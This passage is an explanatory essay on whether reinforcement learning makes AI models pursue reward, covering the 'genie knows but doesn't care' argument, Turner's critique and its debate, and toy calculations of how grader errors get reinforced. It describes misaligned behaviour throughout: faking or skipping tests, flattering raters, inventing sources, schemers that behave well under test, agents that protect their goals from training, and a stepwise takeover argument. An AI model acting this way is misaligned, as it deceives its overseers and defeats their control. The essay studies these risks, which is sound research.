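# Reward-seeking and the argument that AI can know what people want without caring about it

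## Knowing what people want, caring about it, and where reward comes in

Companies train large AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, and in doing so learns a good deal about what people mean and want. In the second, developers set the network tasks, score its attempts and adjust it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One group of arguments about AI risk is based on the difference between these stages. A model may learn to understand human wishes very well in pretraining, then develop tendencies in the second stage that serve whatever the scoring happened to favour. People who accept this still disagree about how bad it is, and in particular about whether the model has to want high scores to pose a serious risk.

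Paul Christiano, who developed the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). His worry starts with training that rewards models for scoring high instead of for helping anyone, so how seriously to take his warning depends partly on what such training instills in a model.

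### The genie that knows

The argument is older than language models. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about any outcome its owner can specify. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't process English, so he enters a picture of her and asks for her distance from the building's centre to increase. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. This outcome meets his request, but he also wanted her alive, unburned and preferably not terrified, and he had specified none of that. Yudkowsky argued that the judgments that define a rescue take a lot of information to write down, and that a powerful optimiser will find any omissions.

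An obvious objection is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous is surely clever enough to see that nobody wanted the explosion. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, had argued along these lines that a system so confused that it took "maximize human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be confused about everything else too, and would never become powerful. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He agreed that a superintelligent system could work out what its makers meant, perhaps better than they could themselves, but argued that this knowledge would affect what the system does only if its goal already gave some weight to what they meant.

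Bensinger argued that timing makes this worse. Programmers have to write the goal into an early, weak version of the system, which he called the seed, and the seed then improves itself. While the system is still simple enough to correct, it cannot help anyone find the mistake in its goal. By the time it can find the mistake, it already has the mistaken goal and no reason to replace it. Telling the seed to adopt the right values once it is more capable does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to specify those values in terms the seed can use.

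"Doesn't care" therefore has a narrow meaning here. Matthew Barnett (2023) points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about the objective its programmers gave it and pursues it to the letter. The genie is indifferent to what the programmers had in mind when they wrote that objective.

### What language models changed

Nobody wrote a goal of this kind into GPT-4, the OpenAI model that prompted Barnett's essay. People asked it for things in ordinary English, and it mostly did what they meant. Barnett argues that this should matter, and that the stock reply ("we never said it wouldn't understand, we said it wouldn't care") misses his claim. He separates three things. The first is understanding human values. The second is having them in a form people can use, namely an explicit function that sorts good outcomes from bad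 about as reliably as an ordinary person would. The third is getting a machine to care about the outcomes that function rates as good.

GPT-4, he argues, comes close to supplying the function. Ask it whether an outcome is acceptable and it generally gives a sensible answer, out in the open where people can check it. It also carries out instructions as intended. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had said in a 2017 talk that the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which goes on filling a cauldron until the room floods, was "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. Barnett does not expect language models to fail at filling cauldrons. He concludes that MIRI's researchers had expected both the specifying and the caring to be hard, that the specifying has turned out easier, and that they should become somewhat more hopeful. He does not say that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI ever thought AIs would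 fail to understand them. (Yudkowsky put a note on his own essay in May 2024 rejecting the second reading. The story, he wrote, concerns how complicated a thing an AI would have to want.)

Defenders of the older argument reply that a system too weak to gain anything by misbehaving would also follow instructions, either because it was pretending or because it had not yet noticed the stranger ways of satisfying its goal. The logic is fair, but the reply is hard to test against Barnett's optimism because both predict the same good conduct. The reply should lose some force each time a more capable model continues to behave well.

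There is also reason to think that knowledge can influence motivation. Bensinger's seed got its goal before it understood people, but language models learn in the opposite order. They have to represent helpfulness and honesty early in order to predict human text, and *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that concepts learned so early are more likely to structure the models' motivations. A model could still know what honesty is without being motivated by it.

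Another objection is that the slogan assumes a goal can be separated from the intelligence that pursues it. Bensinger's genie has, in effect, a slot that holds its goal and an engine that serves whatever is in the slot, so the engine can be brilliant while the goal is wrong. A trained network is a very large collection of numbers, and nobody knows of a place in it where the goal is stored and could be replaced with a better one. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against "goal realism", their name for the belief in such inner goals. Belrose later explained that this was a fallback within a longer argument against the prediction that training will produce schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later for some other goal. The main argument was supposed to work without it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye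 of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

If talk of goals only sums up behaviour, then "knows but doesn't care" can only describe how a model behaves, and a model that did what people wanted in every situation would care in the only sense available. But a network can act against something it understands without having a stored goal. It needs only a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, whether or not a goal lies behind it. Nobody has found a separate place for goals in the human brain either, yet people want things, plan for them and act against what they know others would like. A model could correctly explain that the user wanted a working program and still tend to fake the test results when the program is hard to write.

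### How reinforcement learning works

The most likely place is the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from scored attempts. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of a word, so an essay or a program takes thousands of actions. A grader then scores the result. It may be a person, a set of automatic tests, or a second model trained to imitate people's ratings. The reward is the number computed from that score.

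The simplest family of methods, policy gradient, uses the reward like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy with those parameters takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, where $t$ counts the steps of the attempt. The $\nabla_\theta$ in front of the logarithm gives the direction to change the parameters to make that action more probable. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how big the change is. The return $G_t$ is the total of the rewards from step $t$ onward, with later ones discounted. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives it as $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, at most 1, is the discount.

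Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an attempt, and it applies equally to every step (leaving discounting aside). Suppose a model writes a program that passes its tests, and the reward is 1. Every part of that program, including any useless comments, becomes slightly more probable in similar situations. If the reward is 0, this formula changes nothing. In practice, developers tend to subtract an average score from the reward first, so below-average attempts become less probable.

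Two things have no symbol in the formula. One is what the user wanted. That can affect the update only through the grader, to the extent that the grader judged it correctly. The other is the reason for the action. If one model writes a passing program because it wants to help and another writes the same program because it expects a reward, both get the same $G_t$. (Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Those words are actions too, so if a model reasons about its grader and then scores well, the update makes that reasoning more probable along with the answer.)

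### The argument with the gap in the training objective

This allows a version of the risk argument in which the model knows what people intended, but is rewarded for what the grader approves. It doesn't require an AI that takes instructions too literally, or a programmer who has to write down human values by hand. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the fullest statement of this version, which goes roughly as follows.

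1. A capable model understands what its developers and users intend. It also knows a fair amount about how they will judge its work.
2. Graders err. On some tasks, an output that defeats the intention scores higher than one that fulfils it.
3. Training strengthens dispositions that score well, including those that score well only because the grader errs.
4. In some capable model, the result includes a goal that nobody intended. The model predicts where its actions will lead and picks the ones that serve this goal, in situations far from its training tasks.
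5. Resources, extra running copies and freedom from shutdown help with almost any goal of that sort, so the model seeks them. It also behaves well under test, when misbehaving would cost it the chance.
6. Models become capable enough, and people give them enough access, for this to succeed against attempts to stop it.
7. People lose control over what AI systems do, perhaps permanently.

Bensinger concedes premise 1 to Loosemore, and few people now dispute it. The evidence for premise 2 is good and fairly old. Ngo and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. They also cite language models that produced text that a learned reward function scored very highly but human raters disliked.

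Developers can repair a grader once they see it fail. But Ngo and colleagues argue that penalizing the exploits people catch also teaches the policy which exploits people miss, so a drop in visible cheating is hard to interpret. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano says he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

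Premise 3 is the selection claim, the weaker of the two claims that people tend to conflate when they say "models learn to pursue reward". It follows fairly directly from the formula and premise 2, provided the model tries the exploit at least occasionally, because training can't reinforce an action that never occurs.

The two claims diverge at premise 4, which leaves the model's goal unspecified. The stronger one, the reward-pursuit claim, is that the trained model chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded. Such a model is a reward-seeker, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. This goal would plausibly carry over from task to task, because every training task had a reward.

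Someone who accepts only the selection claim can stop following the argument at premise 3. They expect models to do a good deal of specification gaming (usually called reward hacking), which means meeting the letter of a task or test in a way its author did not intend. For example, a model might skip a test or flatter a user. These faults may do real harm, but a collection of bad habits does not obviously lead to premise 5.

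One can also accept premise 4 and fill the blank with something other than reward. Ngo and colleagues leave the goal open. One of their examples is a toy game in which a policy earned reward for opening boxes and needed a key for each. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting keys was always worthwhile. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the policy kept competently collecting keys that it had no boxes for. It had learned to pursue something that used to lead to reward. The grader in this game made no error, since opening boxes was exactly what the designers wanted. So premise 4 can get some support that doesn't depend on premises 2 and 3. That helps the risk argument as a whole, but it doesn't support the idea that the danger comes from grader errors.

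Watching a model in training often won't show which of these people is right. A reward-seeker, a schemer and a model with many habits can all exploit the same faulty test in the same way. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that such models may still act very differently in deployment, where a competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get what it wants, while the habits would probably not combine into an unprecedented plan.

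### Three definitions of reward pursuit

Researchers who disagree about whether models pursue reward have not always been disagreeing about the same thing.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" strictly, as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. His example is someone who would take the reward of eating pizza without the pizza itself. Whether an agent qualifies depends on its choices, and it need not represent reward internally. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce such agents.

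Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, define a motivation as something in the model that favours actions it believes will lead to a given result. A reward-seeking motivation favours actions it believes will lead to high reward. It may be one of many motivations, and the others may override it most of the time. They add that "motivation" and "belief" are terms for predicting what a model does and need not correspond to parts of the network. The goal-slot objection therefore does not apply to their definition.

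The third definition comes from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Researchers can test for this by changing the belief and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it.

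Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts invoices by date, written with ordinary loops. The grader runs ten tests, one of them very hard, and gives the reward only if all ten pass.

Højmark and colleagues mention in their appendix a model that habitually marks any difficult test "skip". No test fails, so the model gets the reward even though the function does not work. This model is not a reward-seeker under the second and third definitions, because it does not skip tests in expectation of reward. If someone convinced it that the grader now fails every skipped test, it would still skip them. Redwood Research likewise classes such rote tricks as reward hacking and distinguishes them from any motive to be rewarded. Turner's definition is harder to apply. The model always takes the reward without doing the task, and Turner explicitly says that a model need not represent reward to qualify.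 It therefore seems to qualify if we consider only tasks where skipping earns the reward, but not if we also include tasks where skipping forfeits it.

Suppose a model always writes a function that works, and would never trade that for a better score. But it has come to believe that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact Python alternative to loops, so it uses them against the user's request. Højmark and colleagues would count that as some degree of reward-seeking, and Mallen and Shlegeris would say that a reward-seeking motivation influences the model's style. Turner would not call the model a reward optimizer, because it would choose a working function with no reward over a broken one with a high reward.

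A result under one definition may be weak evidence about another. If models nearly always refuse to give up the task for the reward, that is good evidence against Turner's reward optimizer but almost no evidence about the model with the list comprehensions. A model whose coding style shifts with its beliefs about the grader would not necessarily sacrifice anything important for a score. The reward-pursuit claim includes the phrase "because it expects them to be rewarded", which makes it closest to Mallen and Shlegeris's definition. Højmark and colleagues' version is the most practical test of the claim that anyone has proposed.

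The definitions disagree most awkwardly about schemers. A schemer does what the grader likes for as long as that helps it gain power. Højmark and colleagues deliberately do not distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means, so a schemer would register on their measure. Mallen and Shlegeris put it in a separate category because its final goal is something other than approval. A schemer offered Turner's choice between reward without the task and the task without reward would presumably take whichever made its developers more likely to deploy it.

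## The critique that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal

Turner finished his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning believing, as the textbooks say, that a trained agent tries to maximise its reward. He argues against that belief in *Reward is not the optimization target*. On his account, reward changes the agent by repeatedly making some actions more likely in some situations, until the agent has a set of tendencies. Whether a desire for reward is one of them depends on the details of training, and can't be determined from the word "maximise" in a textbook definition.

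The essay also argues that a reward function does not describe which outcomes are good. Turner compares it to a reinforcement schedule, a plan for what to strengthen and when. This argument could be right even if every trained model turned out to want reward. Most of the dispute in the essay's comment thread was about whether trained models would want reward.

### What an update strengthens

Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, and the brain works out which thoughts and decisions led to it, a process called credit assignment. The person had been thinking that it would be fun to see friends, that the shop was close, and that the slice was near enough to bite, so those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. Thoughts about reward don't get stronger, because the person didn't have any. Someone who had been thinking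 "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would become slightly more motivated by reward. Turner accepts that enough of this could produce a person who cares about little else, but he sees no reason to expect it by default.

He then swaps the word "reward" for "cognition-updater", to strip it of its pleasant associations. Suppose a trainer presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, and the robot eventually learns what the button does. Why would it want to press the button itself? Pressing would only make it more likely to press again. (Pope, in a remark that Turner quotes, adds that the robot might well seize the button to stop anyone changing its values, but that this would be power-seeking and not reward-seeking. For someone worried about AI risk, this is not much of an improvement.)

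In the first version of the essay, Turner wrote that reward strengthens whichever computations came before it. Christiano asked in the comments how GPT-3 could then have started to use the meanings of words. It began training with no grasp of meaning, so training evidently creates computations that were not there to strengthen. Turner replied that predicting text gives a network more exact corrections than reward does, but in November 2022 he withdrew the general claim. In the current version, he writes that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, which fits the policy gradient formula better.

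This somewhat weakens the pizza argument. If an update can make an action more likely either by strengthening an old motive or by building a new one, then a model that has never thought about reward could still start to. Turner still expects updates to extend existing motives. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear will probably learn to run from large furry animals in general.

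Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested one way the new motive could appear. An agent sees its own reward among its inputs, becomes curious about the number, and considers whether to try to increase it. Even if it answers no, training would nudge it towards yes, because yes would have earned more reward. Pope objected that the usual algorithms only adjust actions the agent has tried, so they can't reinforce a yes that the agent never gives.

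A small calculation helps here. Say the agent answers yes with probability $p$, and yes earns $\Delta$ more reward on average than no. If a single number in the network sets $p$ through the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, then the average push that policy gradient gives that number is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

When $p$ is one half, this is $\Delta/4$. When $p$ is one in a million, it is about 250,000 times smaller, and when $p$ is zero, it is zero. So Pope is right if the agent never considers pursuing reward, but Dai is right if the agent considers it reasonably often.

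Matthew Gray, another commenter, argued that the agent doesn't need to try anything new. If some parameter sets how much weight the agent gives to reward, and a higher weight would make its already successful actions more probable, the update raises that weight. Turner answered that many other parameters would make the same actions more probable too. An agent that already grabs every lollipop it sees leaves little for the update to improve, so a motive that arrives late gets hardly any reinforcement. This is plausible, but it depends on the relative sizes of different effects, which nobody in the thread had measured.

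### Guarantees that assume the agent tries everything

Textbooks do contain proofs that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward an agent can collect from each state $s$ onwards, and repeatedly revises it. In a world without chance, the revision is

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\right]$$

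where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the state that this leads to, and $\gamma$ is the discount. If one distant state is extremely valuable, its neighbours gain value, then their neighbours do, and so on. Turner imagines that the valuable state involves taking drugs on the other side of the world. If it is worth 1,000 and lies a hundred steps away, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then the starting state gains a value of about 366. Unless something nearer beats that, the agent sets off to take cocaine.

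The proof works because the algorithm considers every action in every state. An agent that learns from experience would have to try them all, and Turner notes that a real one would quickly kill itself that way. Steve Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like the brain, agreed, writing that perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on your own head. Designers will presumably build agents that explore only when it looks like a good idea, and an agent that can use foresight to avoid the anvil can avoid the drug the same way.

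Christiano thought this missed the problem, because reward and the task differ all the time in ordinary training. An agent can therefore learn that they are different without finding some remote and extraordinary reward. He argued that incomplete exploration could leave an agent aiming at the task instead of reward only if the reward function matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an "extremely strong condition".

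### Whatever always comes with reward

Turner agrees that developers select for reward when they keep what scores well, but argues that they also select for many other things, so wanting reward has no advantage over wanting any of those. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Ringer (2023) makes the same point with a video game in which the agent gets reward for reaching a coin. If moving right always leads to the coin, training selects equally for "always move to the right", much as it selected for collecting keys in the game with the boxes.

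This claim depends heavily on the word "always". Christiano's main objection in the comment thread was that a model that understands the world well will tend to score higher by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent, which adjusts the network, to favour reward-seeking over time.

Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, distinguished two cases. In the first, reward matches the task almost perfectly, except in rare situations such as a chance to seize control of the reward. An agent could plausibly go on caring about the task, since it could avoid those situations. In the second, small differences between reward and the task occur throughout training. For example, a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer this particular rater will score highest. It can't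 avoid such differences by being careful about where it explores.

Byrnes replied that other things may not be equal. Regularisation, meaning training pressures that favour simpler policies or smaller changes, could favour a policy that aims at the task even if one that aims at reward consistently earned slightly more. He thought the outcome would depend on the exact algorithm.

One can also accept Finnveden's point and still doubt that reward becomes the model's goal. Suppose raters like long answers a bit too much. A model that tries to answer well averages 0.80, and one that works out what raters like averages 0.82. A model that tries to answer well but habitually pads its answers could also average 0.82. If raters always err in the same way, a habit can earn as much reward as working out what they like. Working out what they like has an advantage when their errors vary from task to task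 and the model can tell which kind it is facing.

Turner partly concedes this. He writes that if training includes both mazes and sonnets, both may reinforce thoughts about reward, while only mazes reinforce maze-specific habits. He adds that such training selects equally strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities, but this is true only if the grader makes no mistakes. Redwood Research gives a related reason to take reward-seeking seriously, which is that it is a simple goal and an agent that has it doesn't need extra reasoning about how reward would serve some other goal.

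### The evolution analogy

Natural selection favoured whatever passed on the most genes, but it did not produce creatures that try to pass on as many genes as possible; people use contraception, for example. Turner concludes that "we select for agents on X, so we get an agent that optimises X" is not a valid inference. He writes that even if reinforcement learning did turn out to produce reward-seekers, the argument from selection would be too weak to show it.

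Christiano agreed that people are poor maximisers of genetic fitness, but pointed out that they have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, which further selection would strengthen. He also thought that Turner set too high a standard of proof, since one policy scoring higher than another is a good reason to expect training to find the higher-scoring one, even without a theorem. The analogy is also weaker for language models, because they have been trained on text about reinforcement learning, whereas our ancestors could hardly have aimed at genetic fitness when they had no idea what it was.

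Turner uses people as evidence in a second way. He thinks that they acquire many of their values through reinforcement learning in the brain, and that most of them end up caring about things like friends and dogs instead of the brain's reward signal. Christiano replied that the brain has a lot going on besides reinforcement learning, and that the fear of death, for example, doesn't look like a product of it. In a footnote to his 2022 essay, Turner also says he thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. This is awkward for his argument because it is close to the choice by which he defines a reward optimizer. But he says that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, and that he doubts they are the same.

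### Agents that protect their goals

Turner also considers an agent that already has a goal. A robot that cares about putting trash away and understands its own training can predict that pressing the button would make it a robot that cares about the button. Less trash would then end up in the bin, so the robot doesn't press the button. Most other goals would give an agent the same reason to avoid becoming a reward-seeker.

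He gave a sharper version in the comments. In it, training has rewarded an agent with 1 for each raspberry, and there is now also a blueberry worth 100 at the end of a maze. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it value blueberries, which would mean fewer raspberries. It therefore never enters the maze, and never gets the update that would have made it value blueberries.

Jacob Cannell replied to Turner that this was a bizarre combination of abilities, since an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward. He bet that EfficientZero, an existing algorithm that learns games by planning ahead, would go for the blueberry. Turner answered that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain, and that many people avoided those vices. The human case did not reassure Gray, because some people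 do become heroin addicts, and others avoid it only because they were warned, which he did not expect to work for a superintelligence. Daniel Filan objected that training in a complicated environment should also teach an agent to try new things in case they turn out to be good. Turner thought that experience would narrow this to new things that don't obviously threaten the agent's current values.

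Even if the argument is right, it is not very comforting, because an agent that steers its own training to preserve its goal will preserve a bad goal as readily as a good one. Byrnes, who defended the argument, said he was very unhappy that agents might lock in their values before those values were exactly what the programmers wanted.

An agent can sometimes protect its goal by seeking reward. If training keeps or discards whole policies according to their scores, an agent that loves raspberries should eat the rewarded blueberry so that training keeps it and its love of raspberries, which is how a schemer reasons. Byrnes thought this strategy made sense when training works like evolution, and that avoiding reward made sense when learning continually changes an agent's motives.

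### Methods that plan ahead

In September 2023 Turner added a note that limits the argument of *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free policy gradient methods. These include REINFORCE, which is essentially the formula given earlier, and PPO, a refinement of REINFORCE that OpenAI and others have used to train language models. A model-based method instead predicts what each action would lead to and picks the action with the best predicted result.

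Gwern, an essayist who writes about machine learning, had objected that model-based methods plainly do optimise reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, searches through possible continuations of a game. Such programs will give up pieces or territory if that makes a win more likely, because only the win earns reward. Gwern argued that with enough search AlphaZero would explore the whole game and act on the true reward at the end, so the network that estimates how good a position is merely saves time. Turner disagrees even about AlphaZero, because much of its strength comes from those learned estimates, which past rewards shaped but which may track something slightly different from reward. He agrees that agents that search directly for reward optimise it, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to maximise reward.

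Gwern's other objection seems to me harder to answer, since it applies within the scope that Turner set.

A model-free algorithm can train a policy that behaves like a planner. He illustrates this with a machine that has two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network that receives no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and if the levers are then swapped, it keeps pulling left until a lot more training has undone the habit. Suppose instead that a network with a memory is shown the rewards it has been getting and is trained in the same way while the levers swap from time to time. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets no reward, and switches to the other lever without further training.

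The second network acts on what it has learned about where the reward is, so it is a reward-seeker in roughly Højmark and colleagues' sense. It became one because the levers moved during training and it could see the results. Language models train on many tasks with different graders, and they can often see test results or instructions about scoring, so they could become reward-seekers in a similar way. The scope note therefore supports Turner's conclusion less than it appears to, because a model-free training method does not guarantee a model-free policy. Byrnes preferred the weaker conclusion that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

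### Whether anyone needed telling

Some readers objected that they already knew this. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk helped write "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper about trained systems that pursue goals of their own. Van Merwijk commented that the paper had already made the basic point, and Hubinger that it was extremely explicit that nobody knows how to get an agent that actually optimises a specified reward function. Turner replied that the paper still calls the reward function the "base objective", which encourages people to think of reward as a goal. Van Merwijk considered this a dispute about words. He said the paper's account of deception makes no sense unless reward works by reinforcement, since a deceptive model does well in training so that training will reinforce it as it is.

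Richard Ngo also thought Turner overestimated how many people were confused, and disagreed with some of his practical advice. Turner had told researchers to stop looking for reward functions that would be safe to maximise and instead work on growing good cognition inside the agent. Ngo answered that developers have few other ways to influence that cognition, so improving the reward function is still a very good way to do it.

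There is decent evidence that the confusion existed. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said that he often had to explain the point, mostly to people who understood it but had not applied it to the rest of their thinking about alignment. Turner later described a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, appeared to claim that trained policies maximise reward by default, though another commenter suspected that the two men had misunderstood each other. Christiano, however, based his argument on what scores well in training, not on the definition of reinforcement learning, so the correction does not refute it.

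### What Turner changed in 2025

By 2025 language models were cheating on programming tests often enough that people asked Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, whether his 2022 essay had been wrong. He nearly agreed, and drafted a post saying it was. On 19 December 2025 he instead published an essay arguing that the term "reward hacking" had misled everyone, including him. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues had used the term for two different things. One is specification gaming, such as writing the expected test outputs into a program instead of making the program work. The other is reward optimisation, in which an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function to return the maximum value. Turner says that what people have seen is "basically pure specification gaming", and that his 2022 essay was never about specification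 gaming.

The distinction is useful, but some cases are hard to classify. If a model has to make a program run quickly and overwrites the timer so that it reads zero, it has arguably done both. Turner's category of reward optimisation also includes models that choose actions because they maximise reward, without tampering with anything. He acknowledges that such a model may behave just like one with other motives, and says that nobody had experimental data on the kind without tampering. The evidence he cites for his original prediction, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* experiment, in which a model almost never rewrote its reward function, bears only on tampering. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AIs, or treating reward as a means to something else. "Pure specification gaming"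 is therefore a fair description of the behaviour, but it doesn't establish the motive.

Turner withdraws one of his old arguments. In 2022 he argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent thought about reward early in training, before other goals had formed, and that early agents would not yet know what reward was. This fits people quite well, since children care about their friends long before they hear about dopamine. But language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins. In the calculation above, $p$ may therefore start well above zero, and training can then strengthen thoughts about reward like any others. Turner admitted in 2022 that he had not analysed what pretraining would change.

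For this reason and two others, he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he once did. Pretraining text contains the stereotype that smart AIs are always after reward, and a model that comes to see itself as a smart AI may seek reward too. He has also found language models much easier to steer than he expected, so he thinks someone could get a model to prioritise reward just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and he has set out what result would prove him wrong.

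### What the critique does not deny

Turner denies that reward will be a trained model's *primary* goal, but he does not reject every weaker claim that models pursue reward. Even in 2022, he expected generally intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values around reward, which Mallen and Shlegeris would count as reward-seeking motivations.

Turner accepts the selection claim. One reader of *Reward is not the optimization target* asked whether a model trained by gradient ascent doesn't end up with high reward anyway. Turner replied that he expected training to find "very high reward policies", but that this didn't mean the model was optimising for reward. His account of training practically requires the selection claim, since a reward given by mistake strengthens tendencies like any other. When Ngo suggested that agents rewarded for lying will tend to become less honest, Turner agreed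 on that point.

Ringer, who shares Turner's view of reward, applies it to the fear that models will learn to deceive the people who rate them. Suppose a model invents a source and the rater, who doesn't check it, likes the answer. The resulting training update makes the model more likely to invent sources, even if it wasn't thinking about the rater.

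## How training strengthens dispositions that profit from grader errors

Turner and Christiano both accept that a mistaken reward strengthens whatever earned it. How much this matters depends partly on how often the grader errs and how often the model happens to find a way to profit from those errors, both of which their exchange left open.

### A coding model with two dispositions

Suppose developers train a model to write programs and score each program with automatic tests. On every attempt, the model acts on one of two dispositions, A ("do what was asked") or B ("make the tests pass"). In 90% of attempts the tests are correct, so the program the user wanted passes and both dispositions score 1. In the other 10% the tests contain a mistake. For example, the user wants invoices sorted oldest first, but the test checks for newest first. Here the model scores 0 if it acts on A and writes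 the program the user wanted, and 1 if it acts on B and writes the program that passes the test. A therefore averages 0.9 and B averages 1.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model acts on B. In a softmax policy, the network has one number (a logit) for each option, and the options' probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of their logits. An average policy gradient step changes each logit by the learning rate $\alpha$, times the option's probability, times the gap between its reward and the model's current average. The current average here is $0.9 + 0.1p$. B is therefore above average by $0.1(1-p)$ and A is below it by $0.1p$. Once each gap is multiplied by the option's probability, B's logit goes up and A's goes down by the same amount, $\alpha \times 0.1 \times p(1-p)$. The log-odds of B, which is the difference between the two logits, grows per step by

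$$2\alpha \times 0.1 \times p(1-p)$$

This is the expression from the dispute between Dai and Pope, doubled because two numbers now change instead of one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) derive the version for any number of options in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

With a learning rate of 0.1, B rises from 1% to 50% in about 5,400 steps, and from 50% to 99% in another 5,400. Over that period, the test score rises from 90.1% to 99.9%, while the share of programs that do what the user wanted falls from 99.9% to 90.1%. Developers who look only at the test score would think training was going very well.

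A model can act on B without pursuing reward. It needs to notice what the tests expect, but it doesn't need to know that anyone computes a number from the results, or that it is in training at all. The selection claim therefore doesn't depend on the reward-pursuit claim, at least in this example.

The example forces the model to choose one disposition before seeing the tests. A real network could learn to do what was asked when the tests look right and to follow the tests when they look wrong. That mixture would also earn a reward of 1 every time, and users with correct tests would never notice a difference.

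### Exploits the model rarely tries

The result depends heavily on B's starting probability. From 10%, B reaches 50% in about 660 steps. From 0.1%, it takes about 51,000 steps, and from one in a million, about 50 million. The learning rate is arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of these numbers are meaningful. For a rare disposition, the time needed is roughly inversely proportional to both its starting probability and its advantage. Making the tests ten times more reliable therefore delays B about as much as making B ten times rarer at the start.

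Shang and colleagues prove more generally that if two reward functions differ only on outputs the model is very unlikely to produce, training on either one gives nearly the same policy, even if every update uses the exact average over all possible outputs. The result holds for a training run of fixed length, and longer runs require those outputs to be rarer. The proof also assumes a simplified policy and a single prompt. They also point out that mistaken rewards below the model's current average usually do little damage, because outputs that earn them don't gain probability. The errors to worry about are mistakenly high rewards for outputs the model already produces fairly often.

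Exact averages also leave out the effect of chance. If each step samples 1,000 attempts, a one-in-a-million disposition turns up about once in 1,000 steps and meets a faulty test about once in 10,000 steps. Whether training strengthens it may depend on a few early samples. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a 2026 post from an AI safety research group, simulates a choice between a faithful solution that earns 0.8 on average, because the model can't solve everything, and a hack that always earns 1. A model that starts out mostly failing learns the hack if the two are equally likely at first. If the hack is rare enough, the model learns the faithful solution first and drifts to the hack only if training goes on for long enough. When the simulation uses small samples, though, some runs from an apparently safe start find the hack early and learn it.

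Some experimental evidence suggests that a model's starting point matters. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle that involved combining numbers to reach a target. The models submitted both the solution file and the test file, so they could cheat by changing the target or making the test always pass. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The others got better at the puzzle.

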